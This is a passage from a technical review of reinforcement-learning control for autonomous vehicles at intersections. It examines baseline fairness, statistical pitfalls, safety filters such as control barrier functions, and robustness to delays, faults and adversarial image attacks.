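| A near-optimal planner | How much of the possible gain the learner achieves, and how much computing it saves |

Beating a traffic light says little about learning, because Dresner and Stone's reservations did so in light traffic with a fixed procedure.

### One learner or several

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection* (Gujgiczer and Szabó, 2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent learning in HighwayEnv. In the single-agent version, one learning car drove among ten or more scripted cars. In the multi-agent version, four learning cars shared a policy, with no other cars at the junction. Each result comes from 100 test episodes, and an episode counts as a success if no learning car collides.

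| Version | Successful episodes | Learning cars that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (deep Q-learning), trained and tested alone | 55% | 0.55 of 1 (55%) |
| The same policy in four cars | 12% | 1.85 of 4 (46%) |
| DQN, four cars trained together | 17% | 2.19 of 4 (55%) |
| PPO, four cars | 62% | 2.05 of 4 (51%) |
| PPO, new reward, larger network, random destinations | 58% | 3.08 of 4 (77%) |
| PPO with training in stages | 81% | 3.14 of 4 (79%) |

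The main comparison is between a 55% success rate for the single agent and 81% for the best multi-agent version. The two versions also differ in algorithm, reward, training schedule and surrounding traffic, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of learning together. The table's second and third rows come closest to measuring it, because both use DQN with four cars. The cars succeeded in 17 episodes in 100 when trained together and 12 in 100 when not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

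The drop in successful episodes from 55% with one learning car to 17% with four is misleading too. An episode with four learning cars fails if any of them collides, so episodes can fail more often even if each car does just as well. The share of learning cars that arrived was 55% in both cases.

An episode can also count as a success when some cars never enter the junction. If all four cars had arrived in each of PPO's 62 successful episodes, the average would have been at least 2.48 arrivals per episode, but it was 2.05. Gujgiczer and Szabó noticed that some cars had learned to stay out of the junction.

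The tuning was also unequal. The original reward gave a car up to 1 point per step for speed, as much as it gave for reaching the destination. Gujgiczer and Szabó suspected that this encouraged reckless driving and cut the speed reward to 0.1, but only for PPO. DQN kept the original reward and the settings published with earlier work. As in Yu and colleagues' comparison with Autoware, the methods compared differ in much more than cooperation.

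### Rivals that the researchers trained themselves

Researchers usually have to retrain baseline learning methods for their own junction, so each baseline's score depends on how well they train it. Two teams can get very different results for the same method, as happened with IPPO on MetaDrive's narrowing road. A comparison may be unfair if the paper runs a parameter search only for the new method, leaves the baselines at default settings, or reports a baseline score far below that method's own published results.

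When a results table includes only learning methods, it can also be hard to tell whether the task was easy. Lifshits and colleagues ran rule-based policies on each of their scenarios to check that it had a collision-free solution. Simple rules could therefore solve every scenario, though perhaps not the same rules in each. But the results table compares MAPS only with two other learning methods, so it doesn't show whether MAPS crossed faster than the rules would have.

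Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, report a 100% success rate with 40 cars at an intersection in MetaDrive. They trained three general-purpose algorithms for 24 hours on a cluster with 256 processor cores. On average, 3.31 cars arrived with DDPG, 10.49 with SAC and all 40 with PPO.

The same PPO episodes averaged 31.43 crashes between vehicles and 14.39 departures from the road. Crashed cars stay in the simulation and can drive on, so a car can crash and still count as a success. One pair can collide several times in quick succession, so the number of crashes is not the number of cars that crashed. In the tests of COIN, a crash ended a car's trip, so COIN's lower success rate is not evidence that it drove worse than OPTIMA.

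Du and colleagues' other experiments are more informative than the headline result, because they show that a small change to the reward reduced crashes far more than communication did. When the cars also shared information while driving, crashes fell by 10%, to 28.37, but the cars took 13% longer to arrive. A penalty for driving less than 5 metres behind another car cut crashes to 14.62. Blaming only the car at fault made no difference by itself (31.77), but combined with the distance penalty it cut crashes to 12.61.

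### Priority rules and first come, first served

The most direct comparison with ordinary right-of-way rules is an early one, *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Automated Driving Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022). Klimke, Völz and Buchholz trained a planner on a roadside server to set the acceleration of every car at a crossing between a major and a minor road. They ran it 100 times for 100 seconds each, with varying demand. One baseline followed static priority rules. The other gave priority to the car closest to the junction but let cars with non-conflicting paths cross together, which made it considerably better than a strict queue.

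The learned planner had the highest median flow, followed by the closest-first scheme and then priority rules. The paper shows the flow rates only in a chart, so the size of the gain is hard to state, but the effect on stops is clearer. Under priority rules, nearly every car on the minor road had to stop. The closest-first scheme let more of them through but made many cars on the major road stop. The learned planner got many cars across from the minor road and kept most of the major road moving, possibly because it adjusted speeds early enough for cars to fit into gaps.

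Klimke and colleagues also replayed the arrival times of 2,446 vehicles from the inD recordings. They counted stops instead of measuring flow, which can't improve when the recording determines how many cars arrive. The learned planner avoided most stops. Traffic was light, at 794 vehicles an hour.

| Collision rate | Priority rules | Closest first | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | 0% | 0% | 0.028% |
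| Recorded arrivals | 0% | 1.918% | 0.584% |

If these are shares of vehicles, the second row means about 47 cars for the closest-first scheme and 14 for the learned planner. Klimke and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to the recording, which shows only a short stretch of the minor road. Simulated cars could therefore appear near the junction at high speed while another car was waiting there. The recorded drivers did not collide, so the reduction in stops came with more collisions, which the flow rates do not measure.

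### Traffic lights

adv.RAIM, also from 2022, controls the speed of every car. Its network reads the other vehicles one after another, so it can handle any number of them. The doctoral thesis by Guillén Pérez (2022), in *Contribution to Enhancing the Cognitive Capability of Intelligent Transportation Systems*, gives the full comparison. The junction had three lanes on each approach, and each test simulated 12 hours of traffic with 200 to 1,200 vehicles per lane per hour. The figures are averages over ten tests, and the percentages follow from them.

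| Controller | Travel time | adv.RAIM's reduction | Time lost to congestion | adv.RAIM's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed light, 10-second phases | 72.75 s | 59% | 43.77 s | 95% |
| Fixed light, 15-second phases | 54.67 s | 45% | 25.58 s | 92% |
| Adaptive light | 43.23 s | 31% | 18.64 s | 88% |
| Earlier system for automated cars | 32.49 s | 8% | 4.87 s | 56% |
| RAIM, the previous version | 31.44 s | 5% | 3.08 s | 30% |
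| adv.RAIM | 29.88 s | – | 2.16 s | – |

The thesis presents the 59% and 95% as gains over the adaptive light, but its table supports them only for the 10-second light. Lengthening the fixed phases from 10 to 15 seconds saves 18 seconds per trip, more than adv.RAIM saves compared with the adaptive light.

The journal abstract also reports a 56% reduction in waiting time compared with other systems for automated cars. This saves at most 2.7 seconds on a trip of about 32 seconds. Travel times varied between the ten tests with a standard deviation of about 3 seconds, so the 2.6-second difference in travel time has a standard error of 1.4 seconds. This difference could be due to chance, unless both systems ran on exactly the same traffic.

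Reinforcement learning can also improve traffic lights. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the average delay in medium traffic was 50.69 seconds with fixed timing, 41.52 seconds with a light that responds to waiting vehicles and 27.22 seconds with learned green times. The learned timing cut delay by 46% relative to fixed timing, without automating any cars. Researchers who want to show that coordinating cars is worthwhile should therefore compare it with a good traffic light.

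The gain is also smaller against a better baseline in work on mixed traffic. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports an average wait of 5.69 seconds in one setting. This is 20% less than with traffic lights (7.09 seconds) but only 11% less than with an earlier learned controller (6.42 seconds).

### Near-optimal planners

A comparison with a good planner can separate the benefit of learning from that of coordination. *Intelligent Autonomous Intersection Management* (Gunarathna, Karunasekara and colleagues, 2022) divides the task between a scheduler that doesn't learn and a learned controller in each car. The scheduler gives each car a time to reach the junction. It treats each lane as a queue and tends to send several cars from one lane in succession, because switching to a crossing lane takes time. The controller then adjusts the car's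 speed so that it arrives on time and at the highest possible speed.

The researchers compared this system, I-AIM, with four others in 30-minute simulations of a junction with two-lane roads. (Their simulator, SMARTS, is not the platform of the same name that Cederle and colleagues used.) Two of the baselines used the same scheduler and replaced only the learned speed control, one with a hand-made heuristic and the other with a linear program that computes the best speed profile for each car.

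| Average travel time as reported | 530 vehicles | 1,080 vehicles | 1,750 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic light | 77.59 s | 235.73 s | 543.18 s |
| First come, first served | 15.21 s | 131.46 s | 388.57 s |
| Scheduler with heuristic speed control | 15.25 s | 98.09 s | 313.34 s |
| Scheduler with linear program | 13.85 s | 94.92 s | 304.44 s |
| I-AIM (scheduler with learned speed control) | 13.66 s | 92.76 s | 302.63 s |

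With 1,080 vehicles, I-AIM's time was 61% lower than the traffic light's, 29% lower than that of first come, first served, and 2% lower than the linear program's. The linear-program scheduler, which involves no learning, achieved 36.5 of the 38.7 seconds that I-AIM saved compared with first come, first served. Nearly all of that gain therefore came from a better crossing order.

The percentages may not apply to whole trips. Gunarathna and colleagues give 20 seconds as the shortest possible time to cover the 400 metres before the junction, yet several entries in the table are below that. The table may therefore list delays instead of full travel times. If so, adding 20 seconds to each entry would reduce the gain over the traffic light with 530 vehicles from 82% to 66%.

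Gunarathna and colleagues tested the "near-optimal" claim with two cars on the same road, comparing the second car's speed profile with the linear program's for the same arrival time. The profiles were close, but this result doesn't show that the crossing order was near-optimal.

The learned controller's main advantage was computing speed. It took 0.0008 seconds on average to choose an action, against 0.65 seconds for the linear program, which sometimes needed more than 3 seconds. It also kept cars closer to their schedules. With 1,750 vehicles, 51 cars missed their scheduled time by more than a second under the linear program, and none did under the learned controller. Gunarathna and colleagues explain that the program's equations did not match the simulator exactly, whereas the learned controller had trained in that simulator and could correct small errors at every step. A real car would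 also differ from the simulator, so the learned controller could lose part of its advantage in timing. A fairer comparison would be with a conventional feedback controller that followed the linear program's profile.

A more recent comparison, *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), used an optimiser for driving as well as for planning. A learned component suggests a speed, and model predictive control works out how to drive. This combination succeeded more often and collided less than either part alone. The learner (PPO) alone succeeded less often than the optimiser alone, even though the optimiser relied on a hand-made rule for avoiding collisions and was often too cautious. The optimiser therefore seems to have contributed at least as much as the learning.

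Neither study compares a learned crossing order with a strong search over possible orders, such as the fast tree search by Xu and colleagues. Researchers in Ulm have compared learned and optimising planners.

### Percentages, percentage points and missing cars

A rise in success rate from 50% to 60% is an increase of 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 20%. Papers often write "%" for both. Zhang and colleagues state that at the intersection, COIN's success rate was 13.58% higher than CoPO's and its collision rate was 12.41% lower. Both figures are in percentage points. In relative terms, COIN's success rate was 18% higher and its collision rate was 76% lower.

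The 2026 study of model predictive control also uses the percent sign for relative changes, as three of its results show. The combined method's success rate was 6.5% higher than the optimiser's and 16.2% higher than PPO's, and the optimiser's was 9.1% higher than PPO's. These figures are consistent as relative changes, because 1.162 / 1.065 = 1.091. If they were percentage points, the last would be 16.2 − 6.5 = 9.7. The same check shows that the three collision figures are relative changes too. A 21.2% reduction in collisions could therefore mean a fall from 10% of episodes to 7.9%, but not from 30% to 8.8%.

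Averages can also mislead if they leave out cars that crash. Suppose 90 of 100 cars have a clear path and cross in 20 seconds, while the other 10 need 60 seconds to cross safely. A policy that gets all 100 across safely averages 24 seconds. A policy that sends those 10 cars into a collision averages 20 seconds over the cars that arrive, so it appears 17% faster. In the COIN study, ITD3 took slightly fewer steps per trip than COIN, but more than a fifth of its cars collided at the intersection.

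Cars that get stuck have the same effect. Fan and colleagues calculate SIGN-MAPPO's crossing time of 35.28 seconds only from vehicles that finished, 97.53% of the total. If the others had each taken two minutes, the average would be 37.4 seconds. The difference is small here, but it would be larger for a method that left a tenth of its cars at the junction. Travel times are only comparable between methods if the papers also state what share of the cars they cover.

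### Why 160 test episodes are not 160 trials

Training starts from random network weights and uses random traffic, so two runs of the same method can produce policies of very different quality. Zhang and colleagues ran 160 test episodes for each method, but these came from only eight training runs. They are not 160 independent trials of the method, because a poor policy from one run worsens the results of all 20 of its test episodes.

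The uncertainty of the average has two parts:

(standard error)² = σ_run² / 8 + σ_episode² / 160

Here σ_run measures how much the policies' true success rates vary between training runs, and σ_episode how much a single policy's results vary between episodes. If σ_run is 8 percentage points and σ_episode is 10, the standard error is √(8 + 0.625), or 2.9 points. Treating all 160 episodes as independent gives 1.0 point, about a third of the correct value. The 160 episodes provide only as much information about the method as 19 independent ones.

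Treating episodes from the same training run as independent can make an inconclusive result look certain. If two methods with this much variation differ by 5 points, a test on all 320 episodes gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The correct test averages the 20 episodes in each run, then compares one method's eight run averages with the other's. Its p-value is about 0.25, meaning that if the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons.

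Testing each policy more often hardly reduces the standard error, which only falls from 2.9 to 2.8 points with 1,000 episodes per policy. Spreading the same 160 test episodes over 16 training runs, 10 for each, reduces it to 2.2 points. Training takes the most time (adv.RAIM took 14 days), which explains why researchers prefer to add tests.

The sample size is the number of test episodes when the claim is about one finished policy, such as how rarely it crashes, but the number of training runs when the claim is that one training method is better than another. Lifshits and colleagues applied a significance test to collisions in 900 training episodes per method, all from a single random seed. Those episodes are not even independent trials of one policy, because the policy changed as it learned. With only one seed, the test can't show that MAPS would outperform the other two methods again if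 all three were retrained.

Three training runs per method are common and leave a lot of uncertainty. *IntNet* (2026), a method in which automated cars communicate, used three training seeds and 100 test episodes, and Fan and colleagues used three seeds with 15 episodes each. If policies vary as much as in the example above, two methods with three runs each must differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With eight runs each, about 9 points are enough.

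Reporting only the best run also overstates a method's average performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the method's mean, or 8 points in the example. Du and colleagues present their best model from training and evaluate it 100 times. The repeated evaluations make that model's result more precise but don't show how well a model from another training run would perform.

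## Testing a safety claim: rare failures, safety filters and missing faults

When a claim concerns one finished policy, the number of test episodes determines the smallest collision rate that the test can rule out. MAPS, the system that broadcasts a shared plan, had no collisions in 100 test episodes. If episodes are independent, a policy that collides in 3% of them would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 without a collision.

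Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n episodes without a failure is about 3/n. This limit applies only to the kind of traffic the episodes were drawn from, which for MAPS means its 72 prepared configurations.

A test with only a few failures provides little more information than a test with none. The results for Yu and colleagues' roadside controller are an example, assuming each setting was tested over 10,000 episodes.

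| Cars under roadside control | Failures in 10,000 episodes | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.002% to 0.072% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the results don't show whether driving more cars makes the system safer or less safe. The researchers would need about 235,000 episodes per setting to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02%. The results do show that Autoware fails more often, since its 531 failures give an interval of 4.9% to 5.8%, far above the others.

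### Simulated failures and real crash rates

A failure rate of 0.02% sounds low, but it amounts to 200 failures per million episodes. Highway agencies usually express the crash rate of a junction per million entering vehicles:

rate = crashes × 1,000,000 / (vehicles entering per day × days)

For example, a junction that 10,000 vehicles enter each day and that has two reported crashes a year has a rate of 0.55 crashes per million entering vehicles. Each episode in the roadside tests contained five vehicles, so 200 failures per million episodes is 40 per million vehicles, about 70 times that rate. Even the lower end of the interval, 0.002% of episodes, is more than seven times the junction's rate.

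These units are only loosely comparable. The simulated failures include timeouts, and a simulator records every contact, while official statistics leave out most minor ones. The simulated cars also arrive together by design, whereas many real cars cross an empty junction. These differences make the controller look worse than it is. But the simulation also leaves out ice, drunk drivers and broken sensors, which cause some real crashes.

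Robotaxi data are harder still to compare, because operators such as Waymo publish crashes per million miles rather than per crossing. Suppose a fleet has two reported crashes per million miles, one of them at a junction. Its junction crash rate is 0.125 per million crossings if it passes eight junctions per mile, but 0.25 if it passes four. Robotaxis also drive among people who don't coordinate with them and who cause some of the crashes, so their record is weak evidence of what cooperation between vehicles would achieve.

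Showing that a failure rate is below one per million takes about three million crossings without a failure, or 4.7 million if one failure occurs. The Nocturne simulator, which runs at 2,000 steps per second, could complete three million ten-second episodes in about 42 hours. On a road, three test cars that each cross a junction 200 times a day would need almost 14 years. The harder problem with simulation is that the limit on the failure rate holds only for the faults and behaviour that the simulation includes.

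### Near misses

Because collisions are rare, researchers also use surrogate safety measures, which record how close vehicles came to colliding. Suppose the paths of two cars cross in a conflict zone 2 metres across. Car A is 4.6 metres long, 20 metres from the zone and driving at 10 m/s. It enters the zone after 2 seconds and clears it after 2.66. Car B is 15 metres away at 6 m/s, so it would enter after 2.5 seconds, while A is still there. B brakes and enters after 4 seconds instead.

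| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until the vehicles would touch if both kept their speed and direction | 2.5 s, before B brakes |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between the first vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the second entering it | 4 − 2.66 = 1.34 s |
| Required deceleration | Constant braking that a vehicle needs to avoid the collision; v²/2d if it stops before the zone | 6² / (2 × 15) = 1.2 m/s² |

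Each measure has gaps. If B had been driving at 5 m/s, it would have entered the zone 0.34 seconds behind A. The time to collision would be undefined for this very near miss because the predicted paths never meet. Time to collision also doesn't measure how hard a car has to brake. A car 1.5 seconds from a stationary obstacle must brake at 2 m/s² if it is travelling at 6 m/s, but at 4.7 m/s² if it is travelling at 14 m/s. Post-encroachment time is defined only if both vehicles pass through the zone.

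Thresholds based on human drivers may also be wrong for connected cars. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at a German roundabout with trained policies and a safety filter. It then estimated the time gap to a circulating vehicle at which an entering car was equally likely to go first or wait. This gap was 3.89 seconds for the human drivers and 1.39 seconds for the policies. Judged by the gap alone, the policies would seem more dangerous, but they had no collisions in 115 kilometres.

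The policies could use such short gaps because every car knew the others' routes and could rely on them to brake. In one case, a circulating vehicle slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another in, although it would normally have had right of way. The median trip took 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. But a gap 2.5 seconds shorter leaves less time to recover if a message is wrong or a car brakes too weakly. The 115 kilometres are too few to show how often that would end in a crash, since by the rule of three they are compatible with up to 26 collisions per 1,000 kilometres.

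Researchers also use near misses as a training signal. *Beyond Safety Filtering* compares a penalty for a short time to collision with a penalty based on a barrier function, a mathematical safety condition explained below. On a score that adds exits and subtracts collisions, the best policy trained with the time-to-collision penalty reached 7.7, and the best trained with the barrier-function penalty reached 8.5. Averaged over all the tested settings, the scores were −2.3 and 7.2. The time-to-collision penalty could work nearly as well, but only with well-chosen thresholds. The averages also depend on which thresholds the researchers tried.

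### Penalties, masks and constraints

The simplest way to make a learned policy safer is to penalise collisions or near misses in the reward, as most of the studies so far have done. In the German roundabout study, researchers trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards, half at the roundabout and half at an intersection, and tested them without a safety filter. On the map where they had trained, policies with a time-to-collision penalty had 0.86 collisions per kilometre. Policies with the best of the three rewards, which checks whether all cars could still brake safely, had 0.05, but their rate rose to 0.59 on the other map, about twelve times as high. A penalty changes what the policy learns in training, and that behaviour may not carry over to a new road.

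In action masking, a program checks whether each possible action, such as braking or changing lane, is safe, and the policy chooses only from those that pass. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff check high-level actions this way for lane changes and intersection crossings in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. Masking suits short lists of actions, but for continuous acceleration and steering, a filter has to alter the action instead.

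Constrained optimisation treats safety as a limit instead of one more term in the reward. The policy maximises its return subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost per episode, for instance the number of collisions, and d is the permitted amount. A common method subtracts λJ_C from the return and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 episodes, the policy currently has five, and the step size α is 10. The penalty weight λ then rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, which penalizes collisions more heavily in the next round. Once collisions fall below the limit, λ falls. The researchers therefore choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty. *BAP-SRL* (2026) uses this update for a single car at a CARLA junction with traffic lights.

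The limit applies to an average, so a policy that crashes in one episode in 100 exactly meets the constraint in the example. *5G-Enabled Safe and Robust Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework...* (2025), a project report, lists this as one of two weaknesses of most safe reinforcement learning methods. The other is that they assume accurate information about the state of the traffic.

Constraints can still make a large difference. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Cooperation for Connected Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, developed SafeR-ADAIM, a central controller for junctions where cars may turn in any direction from any lane. During training, it identifies policy updates that could lead to dangerous situations and replaces them with safer ones. Methods trained without regard to safety had mean collision rates of up to 35.01%, compared with 0% for SafeR-ADAIM.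 A drop from 35% is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size, but the true rate may still be above zero. Zero collisions in 100 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero in 10,000 with a rate of up to 0.03%.

Rule-based inspectors work outside the learned policy and overrule it. For example, the safety inspector of Liu and colleagues replaces actions that are predicted to lead to conflicts. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024) take a more formal approach in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*. They write the requirements for a junction in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, and then compute which states the vehicles can reach.

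### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns safety into a condition on each action. It is a function h of the traffic state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a car that approaches a stopped vehicle, h could be the distance between them minus the required clearance. The car's control u must then satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only at a speed proportional to what remains of it. With γ = 1 per second, a car with 20 metres of margin may close in at up to 20 m/s, and one with 5 metres at up to 5 m/s. If the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

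At each step, a safety filter replaces the action the policy proposes with the closest one that meets the condition. An action that already meets the condition passes unchanged. Finding the closest action is a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

The guarantee holds only if some permitted action satisfies the condition, and sometimes none does. Suppose the car is driving at 14 m/s and can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The condition lets it keep its speed until the margin is 14 metres, but it needs 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres to stop. By the time the filter requires braking, the car no longer has room to stop, and no permitted action satisfies the condition. Engineers then call the optimisation problem infeasible. Many filters respond by triggering an emergency stop, which the guarantee does not cover.

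A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier, but the right value depends on its speed. The roundabout study solves the problem by looking further ahead. At every step, its filter, BH-CBF, predicts what would happen if all cars braked to a standstill along their routes. The backup value B is the smallest margin anywhere in that prediction, and the filter requires

B(next state) ≥ (1 − β) B(present state)

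with β between 0 and 1. In the example, a car at 14 m/s with 28 metres of margin has a B of 28 − 16.3 = 11.7 metres. B reaches zero while the car still has just enough room to stop, so the filter acts before then. A solution always exists, because if B is not negative now, full braking keeps it from becoming negative. This property is called recursive feasibility.

When there are several cars, any two of them can use up the same safety margin at once. To prevent this, each car broadcasts its state and route, and a formula divides the permitted loss of margin between the two. The car that is approaching the other gets the larger share. Each car can then choose its action without knowing the other's.

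### What the filters achieved

To test BH-CBF, the researchers took ten deliberately unsafe policies from an early stage of training and ran them with different filters. Each filter had 60 runs of one simulated minute, with 16 vehicles at the roundabout or 12 at the intersection. All the filters below worked separately in each car.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Vehicles reaching their exit per second | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
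|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| One-step barrier with exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| BH-CBF | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

The one-step filters reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, and every remaining collision followed a step in which the optimisation problem had no solution. Like BH-CBF, model predictive shielding checks whether the cars can still stop, but it replaces a rejected action with full braking instead of the nearest safe action. It was just as safe as BH-CBF and moved traffic almost as well, but switched to full braking about twenty times as often. The safety therefore comes from checking that the cars can still stop, and the barrier function mainly makes the corrections gentler.

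In this test, the safety filter increased the number of vehicles that reached their exits, because a collision ended a vehicle's trip. But the ride was rough. At the roundabout, the median jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) was about four times that of the human drivers.

Training with a filter can also make the policy itself safer. After further training with BH-CBF switched on and a penalty for every correction, collisions with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. There were no collisions during this training, compared with 2.29 per kilometre when the same policies were trained with a time-to-collision penalty and no filter.

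Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022) tested a more hostile situation in an earlier study, *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles...*. Three connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs) crossed a junction in CARLA while another vehicle ran a red light. The method combined a constraint on the distance to the nearest vehicle with action masking. For each action, a quadratic program with a barrier condition checked whether the car could carry it out safely, and the car made an emergency stop if no action passed. The CAVs avoided a collision in 94% of runs with this shield and in 20% without it.

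The remaining 6% fits the weakness of one-step barriers, but it may also come from how Zhang, Han and colleagues define the safe distance. Their definition covers vehicles ahead and behind, in the car's own lane or a neighbouring one, with no separate rule for a vehicle coming from the side. The test also appears to have been small, since all the test results in the paper are even percentages, which suggests 50 runs per setting. If so, 94% means 47 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 99%. That is clearly better than 20%, but not clearly better than the 86% for a version with the same shield and a simpler network.

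### What the guarantee assumes

The researchers proved that cars with BH-CBF cannot collide, whatever actions the policy outputs. The proof depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail at a real junction.

| Assumption | What could violate it |
|---|---|
| Vehicles move exactly as the equations predict | A wet road, worn brakes or a heavy load |
| Every vehicle starts, or later appears, in a state from which all can still stop safely | A car that pulls out from behind a truck |
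| All vehicles cooperate and share their states and routes | A human driver or a cyclist |
| Messages arrive reliably and without delay | A crowded radio channel or a faulty transmitter |

The simulation met all these conditions because it moved the cars with the same equations as the proof. Zero collisions therefore confirm that the software implements the theorem correctly. Thousands more kilometres in the same simulator would add little further evidence of this, and would not show how the filter performs when an assumption fails.

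The margins in the tests were also thin. The filter kept vehicles at least 10 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres from the lane boundary, but guaranteed this only at the sampling instants, ten times a second. Yu and colleagues measured a total delay of about 179 milliseconds between perception and the car's response in their roadside system. At 14 m/s, a car travels 2.5 metres in that time, 25 times the clearance between vehicles. A larger clearance could allow for such delays, but would also rule out some of the short gaps that saved time at the roundabout.

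### Late messages and wrong measurements

Hua and colleagues call safety and robustness in varied and uncertain traffic the primary concern for multi-agent driving, but most tests give the cars correct and current information. Tests that include faults cover one or two each, often on a highway instead of at an intersection.

When messages arrive late, a car acts on where the other cars used to be. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained three cars on information that was one time step old, with a barrier-function shield that used the same delayed information. In 50 simulated highway episodes, the full method had no collisions, and a version without the shield had 42. By the rule of three, zero collisions in 50 episodes is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about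 6% per episode.

In the same results, another version, described as having the shield and no communication delay, had 28 collisions, although fresher information should have made the shield more effective. The label may be wrong, or the policy may have been trained without delay and tested with it. If the description is accurate, the shield does not prevent collisions by itself, and the comparison of 0 with 42 collisions overstates its effect.

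Smith and colleagues also ran the policies on one-tenth-scale cars. With two obstacles on a three-lane track, the full method had no collisions, the version without the shield had three and the version without communication had one. This ranking is plausible, but the counts are too small to estimate the benefit of communication.

The dissertation *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* adapts existing intersection management so that it stays safe despite network delay, computing delay and limited errors in the vehicle model. This is the more direct remedy, because if engineers know the longest possible delay, they can reserve extra space for the distance a car may travel in that time. A lost connection can last any length of time, so the car also needs a plan for when messages stop. The SIGN-MAPPO tests, which dropped messages at random, did not evaluate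 such a plan.

Training can also include sensor errors. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* presents a version of MAPPO that trains on disturbed observations and increases the disturbance step by step. Madi (2022), in *The Effects of Entropy Regularization and Lyapunov Stability Constraint*, added random noise to the measured steering and lane position of two cars. At low noise, a policy trained with a stability constraint had fewer collisions than one trained without it. The first study used highway driving and the second used lane keeping on a straight road, so neither shows what happens when two cars disagree about which is closer to a conflict zone.

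### Hidden and disobedient vehicles

In the red-light test by Zhang, Han and colleagues, the CAVs detected the offending vehicle only once it came into view if the researchers had switched communication off. The share of runs without a collision then fell from 94% to 44%, even though the shield was still active. A filter can't keep a car away from a vehicle that is missing from its data, and by the time the vehicle appears, there may be no safe action left.

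With communication on, other cars and roadside sensors reported the offender, so the CAVs had early warning. The test didn't include an offender that no other car or sensor had detected, and it covered only one kind of violation, at a junction with traffic lights. Where there are no lights, a driver can break the rules by ignoring a car with priority or by stopping halfway across. The hardest SIGN-MAPPO test comes closer to this, with mostly aggressive drivers and sudden manoeuvres, and 8.42% of its vehicles collided.

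BH-CBF divides the safety margin between two cars and assumes that neither will use more than its share. A disobedient vehicle violates this assumption, and a human driver is not bound by the limit. The filter could instead allow for every movement a human-driven car could make, but the car using it might then wait a long time at a busy junction.

### Attacks

An attacker can choose the error that does the most damage, whereas ordinary sensor noise is random. Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, tested such an attack on three cars at T-junctions in CARLA. Each car used a camera image and five numbers, including its speed and steering, and sent the other cars features of what it observed. The attack made small changes to the images, chosen to increase the predicted risk of a collision as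 much as possible, but did not change the five numbers. The table gives the share of 50 episodes in which each car reached its goal.

| Attack | MAPPO: cars 1, 2 and 3 | Robust method: cars 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 66%, 78% | 100%, 94%, 100% |
| On car 2 only | 80%, 0%, 40% | 98%, 82%, 90% |
| On all cars | 40%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 78%, 84% |

An attack on one car also harmed the others. With MAPPO, car 3's success rate fell from 78% to 40% when only car 2's images were altered. Car 3 may have received misleading features from car 2, or it may have encountered car 2 driving badly. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and checking messages would help only with the first.

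The robust method estimates long-term risk and trains the policy to perform well under the worst small change to its observations. A version without the worst-case training did nearly as well when there was no attack. When all cars were attacked, cars 1 and 3 in that version still reached their goals in 78% and 70% of episodes, so most of their improvement over MAPPO did not depend on the worst-case training. Car 2's improvement did depend on it, since car 2 reached its goal in 8% of episodes without the training and 78% with it.

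Busier traffic reduced the advantage. At a four-way junction with seven other vehicles, the three cars trained with the robust method succeeded in 80%, 76% and 80% of episodes without an attack, and in 56%, 58% and 42% when all three were under attack. Training had also used disturbances of the same general kind as those in the test. An attacker could instead send a false position or announce a vehicle that does not exist. BH-CBF would accept such a message because it relies on the states that the cars broadcast.

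## Adding pedestrians: what the studies model and what they omit

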